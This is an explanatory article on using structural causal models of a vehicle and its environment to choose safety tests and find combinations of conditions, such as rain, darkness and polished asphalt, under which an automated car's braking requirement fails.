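# Using causal models of a system and its environment to generate safety tests and find where requirements fail

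## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Causal models can guide the safety testing of machines that operate in open environments, especially automated cars. A causal model is an explicit description of which conditions influence which others, and how. For example, winter makes rain more likely, rain makes a road slippery, and a slippery road increases the distance a car needs to stop. Engineers can use the model to decide what to test, look for rare combinations of dangerous conditions, and find specific cases in which the machine violates a safety requirement.

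Most published work on the method concerns driving, where the need for it is also easiest to quantify. The simplest way to find out whether an automated car is safe is to drive it and count the collisions, but the distance required makes this difficult.

### How far a car has to drive

Suppose collisions happen at random, on average once every $D$ kilometres. The chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is then $e^{-d/D}$. A developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its car averages at least $D$ kilometres between collisions. For that it needs a clean run so long that a car which only just averaged $D$ would have managed it 5% of the time:

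$$e^{-d/D} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = D \ln 20 \approx 3D$$

So the test drive has to be about three times as long as the distance between collisions that the developer wants to claim. To support a claim of 4 million km, for instance, a car must cover about 12 million km without a collision. If it has one collision, the multiplier rises from 3.0 to about 4.7, and the same claim needs about 19 million km.

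Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the required distances are longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as a separate trial that the car completes without a failure with probability $R$. This gives $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$ failure-free miles for confidence $C$. (For rare events this is the same formula as the one above.) In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. That would only establish an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

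These distances are less daunting than they were in 2016. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reported a total of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in February 2026. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is the company's own, but mileage can in principle support a claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles without incident could settle injury and crash rates, but that settling death rates would take impractically many.

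But Waymo accumulated most of those miles only because its cars were already carrying passengers. Mileage is of little use to a developer deciding whether to launch. It is awkward even for an established fleet, because the formula assumes that the car stays the same throughout, and developers keep changing the software. Strigini (2021) concludes from the RAND figures that assessors have to take into account what they know about a system before it starts driving, and that even then confidence may be very hard to reach.

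A collision rate is also an average over whatever conditions the cars happened to meet. However far the cars drive, an engineer can't tell from that rate that the car fails on worn asphalt in the rain at night.

### Hazards with nothing broken

A car can slide into a pedestrian on wet, worn asphalt even when all its sensors and software work as intended. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction and supplies much of the vocabulary used in the rest of the subject.

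ISO (2022) traces such hazards to functional insufficiencies. These are either gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign it doesn't cover, or limits of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a *triggering condition*, something in the situation, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever it was about the sign or the road that led to the mistake.

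ISO allows for several conditions building up together before anything goes wrong. It also suggests the term *potential* triggering condition for a circumstance whose effect nobody has yet established. That distinction suits causal models well, because an engineer can propose potential triggering conditions from a model alone, but somebody has to run a test to establish their effect.

ISO 21448 excludes faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the system. That boundary is reasonable for a road vehicle standard, but it means the conditions in question are mostly unintentional.

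A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what the system must or must never do under stated conditions. For example, if a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into the road ahead, the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian. Requirements are easy to confuse with what ISO calls acceptance criteria, such as a tolerable number of accidents over a given distance. Test mileage helps show whether a system meets an acceptance criterion, but an engineer can check a requirement one case at a time and learn something from a single failure.

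A *scenario* describes a situation and how it unfolds, in enough detail to run as a test. In practice, descriptions start out vaguer, and *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) sets out the usual three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "A pedestrian steps out in front of a car." Adding rain, lighting and road surface as parameters makes it a logical scenario. It becomes a concrete scenario once every parameter has a value and a simulator can load it.

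The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the range of road types, speeds, weather, light and vehicle conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. A failure counts against a requirement only if it happens within the ODD. If the makers excluded rain, for example, a collision in the rain doesn't show that the requirement fails, though it may well show that the car can't detect rain, which is a different problem. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter on the scenarios worth generating, and test engineers tend to use it that way.

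Even after filtering, far too many scenarios remain to test them all. In *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Birkemeyer and Schaefer modelled only the highway situations relevant to one function, adaptive cruise control, and divided continuous quantities such as speed and rain rate into three classes each. They still counted 152 trillion concrete scenarios, which would take close to five million years to simulate at one per second.

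They read ISO 21448 as requiring a set of test scenarios to cover what can occur in the ODD and to help shrink the set of hazardous scenarios, but they find it short of detail on how to choose scenarios that do either. They also reviewed 150 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that existing techniques meet one requirement or the other, but never both. Spreading tests evenly makes no use of what is known about the car, while concentrating them on the car's weak spots sacrifices coverage. A causal model is attractive here because it combines knowledge about the world and knowledge about the car in the same structure.

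### What a structural causal model contains

A *structural causal model*, or SCM, consists of a set of variables, an equation that calculates each variable from its direct causes, and probabilities for the causes left outside the model. The theory owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2000) is the standard reference.

The pedestrian example needs only a few variables. The probabilities below are invented and refer to a randomly chosen encounter in which a pedestrian steps out.

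| Variable | Direct causes in the model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | none | probability 0.25 |
| Rain | winter | probability 0.22 in winter, 0.06 otherwise |
| Night | winter | probability 0.48 in winter, 0.24 otherwise |
| Polished road surface | none | probability 0.05, independent of the rest |
| Detection distance | rain, night | shorter with either |
| Friction | rain, polished surface | lower with either |

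The last step uses physics to calculate whether the car can stop in time. At 50 km/h, the braking distance is about 9.8 metres divided by the friction coefficient, so halving the friction doubles the distance. The car also travels nearly 14 metres for every second before the brakes engage. The *safety margin* is the distance at which the car detects the pedestrian minus the total distance it needs to stop. It is positive when the requirement holds, negative when it fails, and near zero when the requirement only just holds or only just fails.

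Each row of the table is really an equation. For rain one can write

$$\text{rain} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ u < 0.06 + 0.16 \times \text{winter}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where winter is 1 or 0 and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The number $u$ stands in for all the meteorology that the model leaves out.

The equations are causal because they are assumed to hold independently: if somebody forces a change in one variable, only that variable's equation stops applying, and the others still hold. For example, hosing down the road does not change when people drive at night. If the aim were only to record how often the conditions occur together, a large table of frequencies would be enough.

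The links missing from the table are also assumptions. This model has no direct link from winter to friction, so the season affects the car only through rain and darkness. Leaving out a link is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct effect, whereas including one allows for an effect that may be tiny. A real model of winter driving would have to account for ice.

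### Seeing rain and making rain

With the model in place, there are two different questions one can ask about rain and darkness, and they have different answers.

One is about observation. Out of all encounters in which it is raining, how many happen at night? It rains in $0.25 \times 0.22 + 0.75 \times 0.06 = 0.10$ of encounters. More than half of those fall in winter ($0.055 / 0.10 = 0.55$), although winter makes up only a quarter of the whole. Rain is therefore evidence of winter, and winter means more driving in the dark:

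$$P(\text{night} \mid \text{rain}) = 0.55 \times 0.48 + 0.45 \times 0.24 = 0.372$$

The other question is about *intervention*. Somebody makes it rain, with sprinklers on a test track or a switch in a simulator, regardless of the season. Pearl writes this as do(rain). The equation for rain no longer applies, so rain is no longer evidence of anything, and winter keeps its ordinary probability of 0.25:

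$$P(\text{night} \mid do(\text{rain})) = 0.25 \times 0.48 + 0.75 \times 0.24 = 0.30$$

Rain does not cause darkness, so 0.30 is just the overall share of encounters that happen after dark. The first answer is seven percentage points higher entirely because of the common cause.

A simulator that switches rain on independently of everything else produces a different mix of conditions from the one drivers meet. Suppose a car fails exactly when it is both raining and dark. It would fail in 37.2% of rainy encounters on the road but in 30% of them in the simulator, so the developer would underestimate the failure rate in rain by about a fifth.

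A fifth is not a disaster, and many safety estimates are worse than that for other reasons. The error compounds, though, as more conditions share a cause. Take three conditions that each behave like rain in the example, with probability 0.22 in winter and 0.06 otherwise. Each occurs in 10% of encounters, so independent switches would produce all three together once in a thousand. The true figure is about 2.8 in a thousand. Rare combinations are exactly where independent sampling goes most wrong. (It can also go wrong in the reassuring direction: when a common cause makes one condition likelier and another less likely, independent switches produce the pair too often.)

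Whether 0.372 or 0.30 is the right number depends on the question. Estimating how often the car will fail on real roads requires the observed mixture, which gives 0.372. Estimating what rain itself does to the car requires the intervention, which gives 0.30. Driving logs alone can mislead about the effect of rain. In the example, 37.2% of rainy encounters happen at night, compared with 29.2% of dry ones, so simply comparing wet and dry collision rates would attribute some of the harm caused by darkness to rain. A tester with a causal model can answer both questions, while one with only logs or only an independent simulator can answer just one and may not realize which.

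Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a similar point about the learned "world models" that AI systems increasingly use to anticipate their surroundings. Such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions. A safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety, and Zou argues, citing Pearl, that an ordinary prediction isn't enough to determine this.

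### What would have happened

A *counterfactual* is a question about what would have happened in one particular case if one thing had been different. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian on a rainy winter night on polished asphalt. Would it have stopped on an unpolished surface?

Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first infers the background causes from everything known about the case, the second changes the one thing in question, and the third reruns the equations with the background causes held fixed. This is easy for the polished surface, because detection distance and friction in the example follow exactly from the listed conditions. The rerun keeps the rain and the darkness, removes the polish, and shows whether the margin turns positive. If the engineers had added dark clothing as a background cause of late detection, and this pedestrian had been wearing black, the rerun would keep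 the black clothes. An intervention would instead average over all pedestrians.

Counterfactual questions require more of the model than the other questions do. Suppose we want to know whether it would still have rained on that same rainy winter night had it not been winter. Since it did rain, the random number $u$ must have been below 0.22. Rain outside winter needs $u$ below 0.06, so the answer is $0.06/0.22$, or about 27%. But the model could equally have a separate random number for each season. All the probabilities in the table and the results of every possible experiment would stay the same, yet the answer would drop to 6%. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires an argument about how the weather works, because no data set can distinguish them.

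This is less of a problem for safety testing than it sounds, at least in simulation, because a tester who controls the simulator's random numbers can rerun the same encounter with only the polish removed. Nobody investigating a real collision can do that. The important question is then whether the simulated encounter resembles the real one.

### What engineers get out of it, and in what order

The method has three products. The first is a set of *test conditions*, each with a stated reason for running it. Rain, for example, is included because it affects both detection distance and friction, through paths shown in the model. The second is a list of rare combinations worth attention. In the example, rain, night and polished asphalt coincide in about one in 540 encounters, so a test driver could go a long time without meeting all three at the moment a pedestrian steps out. The third is the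 *counterexample*, a specific set of conditions inside the ODD under which the requirement fails.

Engineers first build a causal model. Epidemiologists commonly draw their causal graphs by hand, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes, while some tools for generating driving scenarios learn theirs from data. Engineers then derive test conditions, search for dangerous combinations, and run those combinations to see which failures are real. Finally, they have to judge how strong the results are as evidence and let people outside the team look for flaws in them. The method can also complement other ways of testing. According to the same paper, testers can use scenario data that another technique has already produced to explain why particular scenarios failed.

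Some research groups want to use the model for more than selecting tests. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) extends SCMs with symbolic constraints and explicit uncertainty. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would prove an AI system's safety against a formal model of its world.

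In industry, the work is closer to a loop. In *CausalOps* (2023), a proposed life cycle for causal models in companies, domain experts state what they expect, such as that heavy rain makes a crash more likely, and developers turn each expectation into an automatic test. Only after the model passes these tests do engineers use it to extract safety-relevant combinations of parameters. They keep checking the model afterwards. In one illustration, its estimates drift away from the results of simulation tests depending on the time of day, so the engineers go back and add a missing influence to the model.

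## Building the causal model and checking it against data

Engineers build the model backwards from the failure they want to prevent. In the running example, the hazard is hitting a pedestrian, and the requirement is that a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time. A variable belongs in the model if changing it could change the safety margin, directly or through another variable.

The requirement has to come first because a model that is adequate for one purpose can be useless for another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of an AI system whose internal model of the world is good enough to predict its rewards but may omit physical contact or other people's intentions, which a safety constraint can depend on. A causal model made for emergency braking is similarly of little use for lane changes until someone has reviewed its variables.

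### From a requirement to equations

Candidate variables come from ODD standards, hazard analysis and incident records. Standards such as ISO 34503 are a good checklist because they divide the driving environment into scenery, environmental conditions and moving road users. In a hazard analysis, engineers ask which conditions could degrade each function of the car, such as detecting a person or braking. Incident records add conditions that the standards and hazard analysis missed, such as a bend where cars keep sliding.

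Each variable needs a definition precise enough that two people would record the same value. "Night" could mean that the sun has set, or that the light has fallen below some level. Under the second definition, a heavy rain cloud late in the afternoon can change the value from day to night, so the model needs an arrow from rain to night. The running example uses the sunset definition.

To decide whether to draw an arrow from A to B, engineers imagine forcing A to change while holding every other variable in the model fixed. If B would still change, they draw the arrow. They will often be unsure, and then they have reason to lean toward drawing it, because a missing arrow can hide a hazard, whereas an unnecessary one wastes some tests. But a graph in which everything affects everything doesn't help them choose tests, and no data could contradict it.

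The equations come next. Suppose the car detects a pedestrian at 60 metres in dry daylight. Rain shortens that by a quarter and night by a third, which leaves 30 metres on a rainy night. Suppose also that the friction coefficient is 0.80 on dry asphalt, 0.75 if the asphalt is polished, 0.55 if it is wet, and 0.35 if it is both. The brakes engage half a second after detection, and in that time the car covers 6.9 metres. The safety margin in metres is then

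$$m = d - 6.9 - \frac{9.8}{\mu}$$

where $d$ is the detection distance and $\mu$ is the friction. (These numbers are as invented as the probabilities.) On ordinary asphalt on a rainy night, the car stops with about 5 metres to spare.

Water and polish together reduce friction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Water takes 0.25 off the friction of ordinary asphalt and polish takes off 0.05, so an engineer who had measured only those two effects would expect 0.50 on a wet, polished road. At 0.50, the car would stop on a rainy night with 3.5 metres to spare, but at the true value of 0.35 it needs nearly 5 metres more than it has. The additive model and the correct one have the same arrows, so an engineer can get the graph right and still miss the failure.

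This is a reason to draw the model before collecting the data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a workflow in which engineers use a causal model to turn general domain knowledge into specific requirements for data and machine-learning models. The paper demonstrates the workflow on an industrial fault-detection system. For the car, one such requirement would be that the friction data include wet, polished asphalt.

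Probabilities are easy to take from the wrong population. Weather stations report how much of the time it rains, but the probability in the example is the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in rain. If it rains 18% of the time in a city and people walk half as much when it rains, about 10% of encounters will happen in rain.

Finally, the engineers write down their assumptions, including the source of each number, the form of each equation and every arrow they left out. Assumptions of independence deserve the most suspicion, particularly those about components inside the car. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose most of the misses happen in heavy road spray, which is present in 2% of encounters and makes each sensor miss 40% of the time. Each sensor still misses 1% of pedestrians overall,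 but both now miss together about once in 310 encounters. *Towards Safe World Models* asks researchers to make such assumptions explicit because a safety monitor may share sensors or a clock with the system it monitors, and fail along with it.

### Structural causal world models

Zou and colleagues at the University of York want to derive both safety requirements and tests from a causal model. They describe their structural causal world model (SCWM) as an interpretable and machine-verifiable representation of the circumstances under which a system can operate safely. It covers the environment, the context and the system's internals. A structural causal model already has causal links and probabilities, so the SCWM's main addition is symbolic constraints, which are logical statements that a computer can check.

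The running example can illustrate what constraints make possible. Take two of them: the safety margin must never be negative, and friction inside the ODD can be as low as 0.35. Working backwards through the equation gives

$$d \ \geq\ 6.9 + \frac{9.8}{0.35} \approx 35 \text{ metres}$$

The requirement on the whole car has become a requirement on its perception, which must detect a pedestrian from at least 35 metres wherever the road may be wet and polished. In the model, the car detects pedestrians at 30 metres on a rainy night. The developer can improve the sensors, exclude those conditions from the ODD, or make the car drive more slowly in them. At 45 km/h it needs about 29 metres to stop, just within the distance at which it detects pedestrians. Zou and colleagues list both kinds of step among the uses of an SCWM, calling them "systematic requirement propagation" and "context-aware refinement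 of safety constraints".

Analysts can carry uncertainty about the numbers through the model in the same way. If a survey of 200 road sections found 10 polished ones, the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 9%. The combination of rain, night and polish would then occur between once in 300 encounters and once in almost 1,000, a range that the single figure of one in 540 leaves out.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the environment and the system because they allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. Requirements can be judged complete only relative to the variables in the model. Consistency is easier to check. Suppose a second requirement limits braking to 3 m/s² to protect passengers and the traffic behind. The car then needs 39 metres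 to stop from 50 km/h. It has 40 metres on a dry night and 45 on a rainy day, but only 30 on a rainy night. The two requirements therefore conflict only on rainy nights, which someone comparing them could easily miss.

Other ways of describing a driving environment make such a conflict harder to find. An ODD taxonomy lists rain, darkness and road surfaces, so reviewers can check that nobody has skipped an entry, but it doesn't link rain to friction. SOCA, a method of domain analysis for automated driving, represents traffic situations as arrangements of zones and groups those that require the same behaviour. This helps engineers argue that they have specified a behaviour for every class of situation, but it doesn't explain why certain conditions occur together.

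Bayesian networks of driving contexts come closer to an SCWM, since they assign probabilities to weather, lighting and perception errors and connect them with arrows. But those arrows need not be causal, so a network may wrongly predict the effects of interventions. If the arrows are causal, an SCWM differs mainly by adding constraints, the derivation of requirements and the equations that counterfactuals need. The York group seems to contribute more by combining these parts in a form that a machine can check than by offering a new theory of causation.

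Zou and colleagues present the approach as domain-agnostic, though they illustrate it with automated driving. Worked examples can show that an engineer is able to derive requirements this way. Two teams would have to analyse the same system independently and compare their findings to determine whether the approach catches more than an ordinary hazard analysis.

Some of the same researchers work on SAFER-ADS, a University of York project on how developers could safely use frontier AI models in automated driving. According to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the project received £460,000 from the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directs at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The team, led by Simon Burton, planned to simulate real-world scenarios and study what happens when assurance must extend from narrow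 components, such as object classifiers, to AI with a broader role. It also planned to write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards.

### What a missing arrow predicts

Engineers can check a causal graph against data by testing the independences it implies. If the graph has no arrow between two variables, they should be independent once the right other variables are held constant. A driving log can show that they are still dependent, which is evidence against the graph.

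| Missing arrow | What the log should show | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Between rain and night | Within each season, darkness is equally common in wet and dry encounters | A definition of night based on light level |
| Between polish and rain | Polished surfaces are equally common in wet and dry encounters | Older roads in the rainier part of the ODD |
| From night to friction | Among wet encounters, friction is the same by day and by night, and likewise among dry ones | Dew or frost |
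| From winter to detection distance | For the same rain and light, detection distance is the same all year | Dark winter coats |

The first row shows why it matters what the engineers hold constant. Across the whole year, rainy encounters are dark more often than dry ones because winter brings more rain and more darkness. This is consistent with the graph, which predicts that the difference disappears when the engineers compare only winter encounters.

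A log of 10,000 encounters would contain roughly 550 rainy winter encounters and 1,950 dry winter ones. Suppose 56% of the rainy ones are dark, compared with 48% of the dry ones. If the graph were correct, a gap that large would appear by chance in only about one in a thousand such logs, so the engineers should look for a link missing from the graph. A log of 200 encounters would contain only about 11 rainy winter ones. The standard error on the gap would then be 17 percentage points, so an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Passing such tests on a small log is therefore only weak evidence that the graph is correct.

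Large models have the opposite problem, false alarms. Twenty variables form 190 pairs. If 40 pairs have arrows, each of the other 150 implies a test, and at the usual 5% threshold a correct graph will fail seven or eight of them on average. Engineers can set a stricter threshold, but then they will miss weaker links. It is probably better to investigate a failed test than to assume the graph is wrong.

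How the log was made matters as much as its size. Developers often keep only interesting moments such as near misses. Suppose they keep every encounter with a margin below 11 metres and discard the rest. In the running example, all of these happen in the rain. On ordinary asphalt the margin drops below 11 metres only at night, so every daytime encounter in the log took place on polished asphalt, compared with just 5% of the night-time ones. An engineer testing for independence would find a very strong association between daylight and polished asphalt, although none exists on the road. Incident databases have the same flaw because they contain only incidents, so they can help suggest variables but are poor for testing the links between them.

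### Graphs that fit the same data equally well

A model can pass every test and still have arrows pointing the wrong way. In the example, winter causes both rain and night. If the first arrow is reversed, rain causes winter and winter causes night. Both graphs imply only that rain and night are independent once the season is fixed. With suitable probabilities (10% for rain, and a 55% chance of winter given rain), the wrong graph reproduces the original's figures exactly, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

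Two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*. A collider is a variable with arrows from two others that are not linked to each other. Friction is a collider because rain and polish both affect it. Rain and polish are independent overall but become related once friction is known. For example, if a road is slippery but dry, polish becomes a more likely explanation. No other arrangement of those two arrows produces this pattern, so data can determine their direction, provided there is no hidden common cause.

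An intervention can distinguish between causal graphs that fit the observed data equally well. If rain caused winter, turning on the sprinklers would make darkness more likely, and 37.2% of encounters with the sprinklers on would happen at night. If winter causes rain, the figure stays at 30%. The direction of the arrow is obvious in this example, but inside the car it can be far from obvious. Suppose the logs show that the classifier's confidence drops at about the time the tracking software loses a pedestrian. Either could be causing the other, and even a year of logs might not show which. A tester can find out with two short experiments in a simulator, first forcing the confidence down to see whether the tracker loses the pedestrian, then forcing the tracker to lose the pedestrian to see whether the confidence drops.

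### Experts, algorithms and language models

Most causal graphs start with experts, who are especially good at judging the direction of an effect. It is easy to tell, for example, that weather doesn't change the season. Experts are worse at estimating how strong an effect is, and they tend to leave out anything they have never seen go wrong. They may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If five perception engineers agree on a graph but none of them has ever worked on road surfaces, they don't count as five independent sources.

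Causal discovery algorithms draw the graph from data. One common type begins by linking every pair of variables and then removes a link wherever it finds an independence. It then identifies the colliders, which fix the directions of some links, and works out any other directions that follow. In the running example, given a huge and well-sampled log in which detection distance and friction also vary a little for unrelated reasons, it would recover every link, and every direction except those of the two links next to winter, which any expert could supply.

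Learning the graph from real logs is harder. There are 29,281 possible graphs on five variables and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ on ten, so algorithms have to take shortcuts, and an early mistake about one independence can lead to errors in later arrows. Hidden common causes produce false links. Simulators also contain many exact formulas, which can make real links disappear. If detection distance followed exactly from rain and darkness, the rain could be inferred from the distance. Rain would then add no information about friction once the distance was known, and the algorithm could delete the real arrow from rain to friction.

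A well-designed car can also mislead the algorithm. If the car slows in the rain just enough to offset the longer braking distance, the log will show no relation between rain and the safety margin. The algorithm may then drop rain from the list of dangers, even though the car is safe in the rain only because its software compensates.

Work on learned world models suggests a related problem with how the data were collected. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes an experiment by David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero with a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, their method recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. These figures don't carry over to causal models, because recovering variables from images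 is a different task from drawing arrows between variables. But the concern about goal-directed data still applies, because driving logs consist almost entirely of such behaviour, and drivers avoid the combinations a safety engineer would like to see.

Language models, the newest source, can propose dozens of variables and arrows within minutes, and ARIA has a technical area in which frontier AI helps experts build mathematical models of complex real-world processes. In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) credit language models with common sense but try to connect them to causal world models because, in their view, planning and reasoning arguably require a causal understanding of the environment. Common sense about cars would include the fact that rain makes roads slippery, but not how much farther one particular camera can see on a dry night than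 on a wet one.

These systems may have more trouble with equations than with arrows. In *ScratchWorld*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI models work out what follows from an executable rule, and found that the models often react to an intervention without following the rule that determines the new value. In the running example, the equivalent mistake would be knowing that rain on polished asphalt reduces friction but putting the friction at 0.50.

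Drafts of this kind need to be tested on more than whether the graph looks right. Batzoglou (2026) notes in *ReplaySCM* that most causal benchmarks for language models score only local answers or the structure of the graph. His benchmark contains 1,300 items, each with a hidden causal model of true-or-false variables. The AI system sees the results of a limited number of interventions and has to write the mechanisms as formulas. A program then runs the formulas on both seen and unseen interventions and scores the results. A safety team could test any drafted model this way, whoever drafted it, by holding back some track or simulator experiments and checking whether the equations predict their results.

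### Time, feedback and other road users

The running example treats an encounter as a single moment, but real encounters contain feedback loops. A car slows down, the pedestrian sees this and starts to cross, and the car brakes harder in response. Without time in the model, the arrows between the car's speed and the pedestrian's movement form a cycle, so there is no order in which to calculate the variables.

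The usual way to remove such a cycle is to give each variable a separate copy for each time step. The car's speed then affects the pedestrian's movement half a second later, which affects the car's speed half a second after that, so the arrows only point forwards in time. This works only if the steps are shorter than the reactions. If a pedestrian reacts within 0.4 seconds and the log has one entry per second, cause and effect are recorded in the same entry and the graph has a cycle again.

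If each road user has eight variables, copied ten times per second, a ten-second encounter needs 800 variables per road user. The number of road users also changes as they come and go, but an ordinary SCM has a fixed set of variables.

Howard and Kunze (2025) address both problems in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*. Their representation of time takes up the same amount of space however long the encounter lasts. Engineers can also assemble a model from self-contained modules, so a team could, for instance, replace its model of pedestrians without rewriting its model of the car.

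A change in the number of road users can violate causal stationarity, the assumption that the same causal relationships apply at every moment. When a second pedestrian steps out, the car's braking depends on a variable that did not exist before. Howard and Kunze prove that an SCM can include sets whose membership changes and still keep a relaxed form of stationarity. For example, a rule that the car brakes for the nearest person in its path stays the same whether there is one person or five. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024), another version of the work, adds two case-study architectures that use the extensions.

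These results are about what an SCM can represent. Modelers still have to find out how a hesitant pedestrian responds to a slowing car, which is probably harder than representing that response in an SCM. Pedestrians may also change their habits as they learn how automated cars behave, which would make the model's equations out of date.

### Variables nobody listed

Every step so far uses only variables that somebody has thought of, and nobody can list every variable that matters on an open road. This is the main objection to using causal models for safety, and checking the graph against data only partly answers it. A hidden variable that affects two recorded ones, as spray affects both sensors, creates an association that the graph doesn't predict, so engineers may notice it. If it affects only one, as a diesel spill affects friction, it looks like extra noise.

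*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibration alone cannot make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure. A model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. A model that leaves out polished asphalt could correctly put the failure rate on rainy nights at 5% but not show that every failure happens on that surface.

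One response is to keep checking the model after the car is on the road. Zou argues that a deployed vehicle must continuously determine whether the conditions and sensing assumptions behind its validation still hold, and how safety is affected if they don't. Engineers can compare each predicted safety margin with the observed one and investigate large discrepancies. In the CausalOps example, investigating a discrepancy revealed an influence missing from the model. But the first sign of a missing variable may be a collision, so monitoring works best where near misses are much more common than collisions and have the same causes. It also needs instruments that the missing variable doesn't affect.

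Another reply is to admit the gap and estimate its size. Suppose engineers have investigated every surprising result in 20,000 encounters, and six of the causes they found have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter involves a cause not seen before is then about 6 in 20,000, or 0.03%. Reviewers can debate that figure, which is better than implicitly assuming the chance is zero. But the estimate covers only surprises the engineers could notice, and it assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. It also does not measure how much harm an unseen cause would do.

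The developer can also restrict the ODD so that the system meets fewer conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for AI agents, treats the ODD as a certified subset of possible world states. Every guarantee that depends on the ODD lapses outside it, and a monitor uses the probability that the system is outside as a risk score. This approach depends on detecting the boundary, and developers can't write a rule to exclude a condition they haven't thought of. A rule against driving in heavy rain, for example, doesn't exclude diesel spills. Restricting the car to particular streets that engineers have surveyed helps more, because it excludes any condition found only on other streets, even if nobody has listed it, but spills can still happen on the surveyed streets.

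None of these replies shows that the model is complete, so the model alone is not enough to conclude that a requirement holds throughout the ODD. Incompleteness matters much less when the model is used to find failures. If a tester uses the model to choose a combination of conditions and the car then fails to stop on a real track, the failure is real regardless of what the model left out.

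## Deriving test conditions from the model

Once engineers have a checked model, they can work backwards from the requirement to the conditions worth testing. They start at the safety margin, follow the arrows in reverse, keep every variable they reach and drop the rest.

In the running example, following the arrows back from the margin leads through detection distance and friction to rain, night, polish and winter. A driving log would contain many other variables, such as the number of cyclists nearby. The engineers leave that number out because no arrow leads from it to the margin. A tool that ranked variables by correlation might well select it, because fewer people cycle in the rain and so a low count tends to go with a small margin.

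Winter affects the margin only through rain and night. Once a tester sets both directly, the season makes no further difference to the car and matters only for estimating how often the conditions coincide. The tester therefore needs to set only rain, night and polish.

Testing only the conditions that have a causal path to the requirement eliminates more combinations when the model is larger. Twenty conditions with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. If only six of those conditions have a path to the requirement, 729 combinations remain.

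### Where the margin runs out

The numbers in the example so far were first estimates. Suppose the engineers have now measured the car on a test track and use the results from here on. (The measurements are invented too.) The car detects a pedestrian at 60 metres on a dry day, at 45 metres with either rain or darkness, and at 30 metres with both. Its margin is

$$m = d - \left(0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right)$$

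This is the earlier formula with the speed $v$ (13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h) and gravity $g$ (9.81 m/s²) written out.

| Rain | Night | Polished | Detection (m) | Friction | Distance to stop (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 60 | 0.8 | 19.3 | +40.7 |
| no | no | yes | 60 | 0.7 | 21.0 | +39.0 |
| no | yes | no | 45 | 0.8 | 19.3 | +25.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 45 | 0.7 | 21.0 | +24.0 |
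| yes | no | no | 45 | 0.5 | 26.6 | +18.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 45 | 0.3 | 39.8 | +5.2 |
| yes | yes | no | 30 | 0.5 | 26.6 | +3.4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 30 | 0.3 | 39.8 | **−9.8** |

The requirement fails only when rain, night and polished asphalt occur together. The other cases that came closest to failing were rain at night on ordinary asphalt, with 3.4 metres to spare, and rain by day on polished asphalt, with 5.2 metres.

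As with the first estimates, an engineer who added up the separate effects of rain, night and polish would expect a margin of 1.6 metres and miss the failure. Polish reduces the margin by 1.8 metres on a dry road but by 13.1 metres on a wet one.

Yes-or-no conditions also hide the point at which the failure begins. Setting the margin to zero and solving for friction gives

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2g\,(d - 0.5v)}$$

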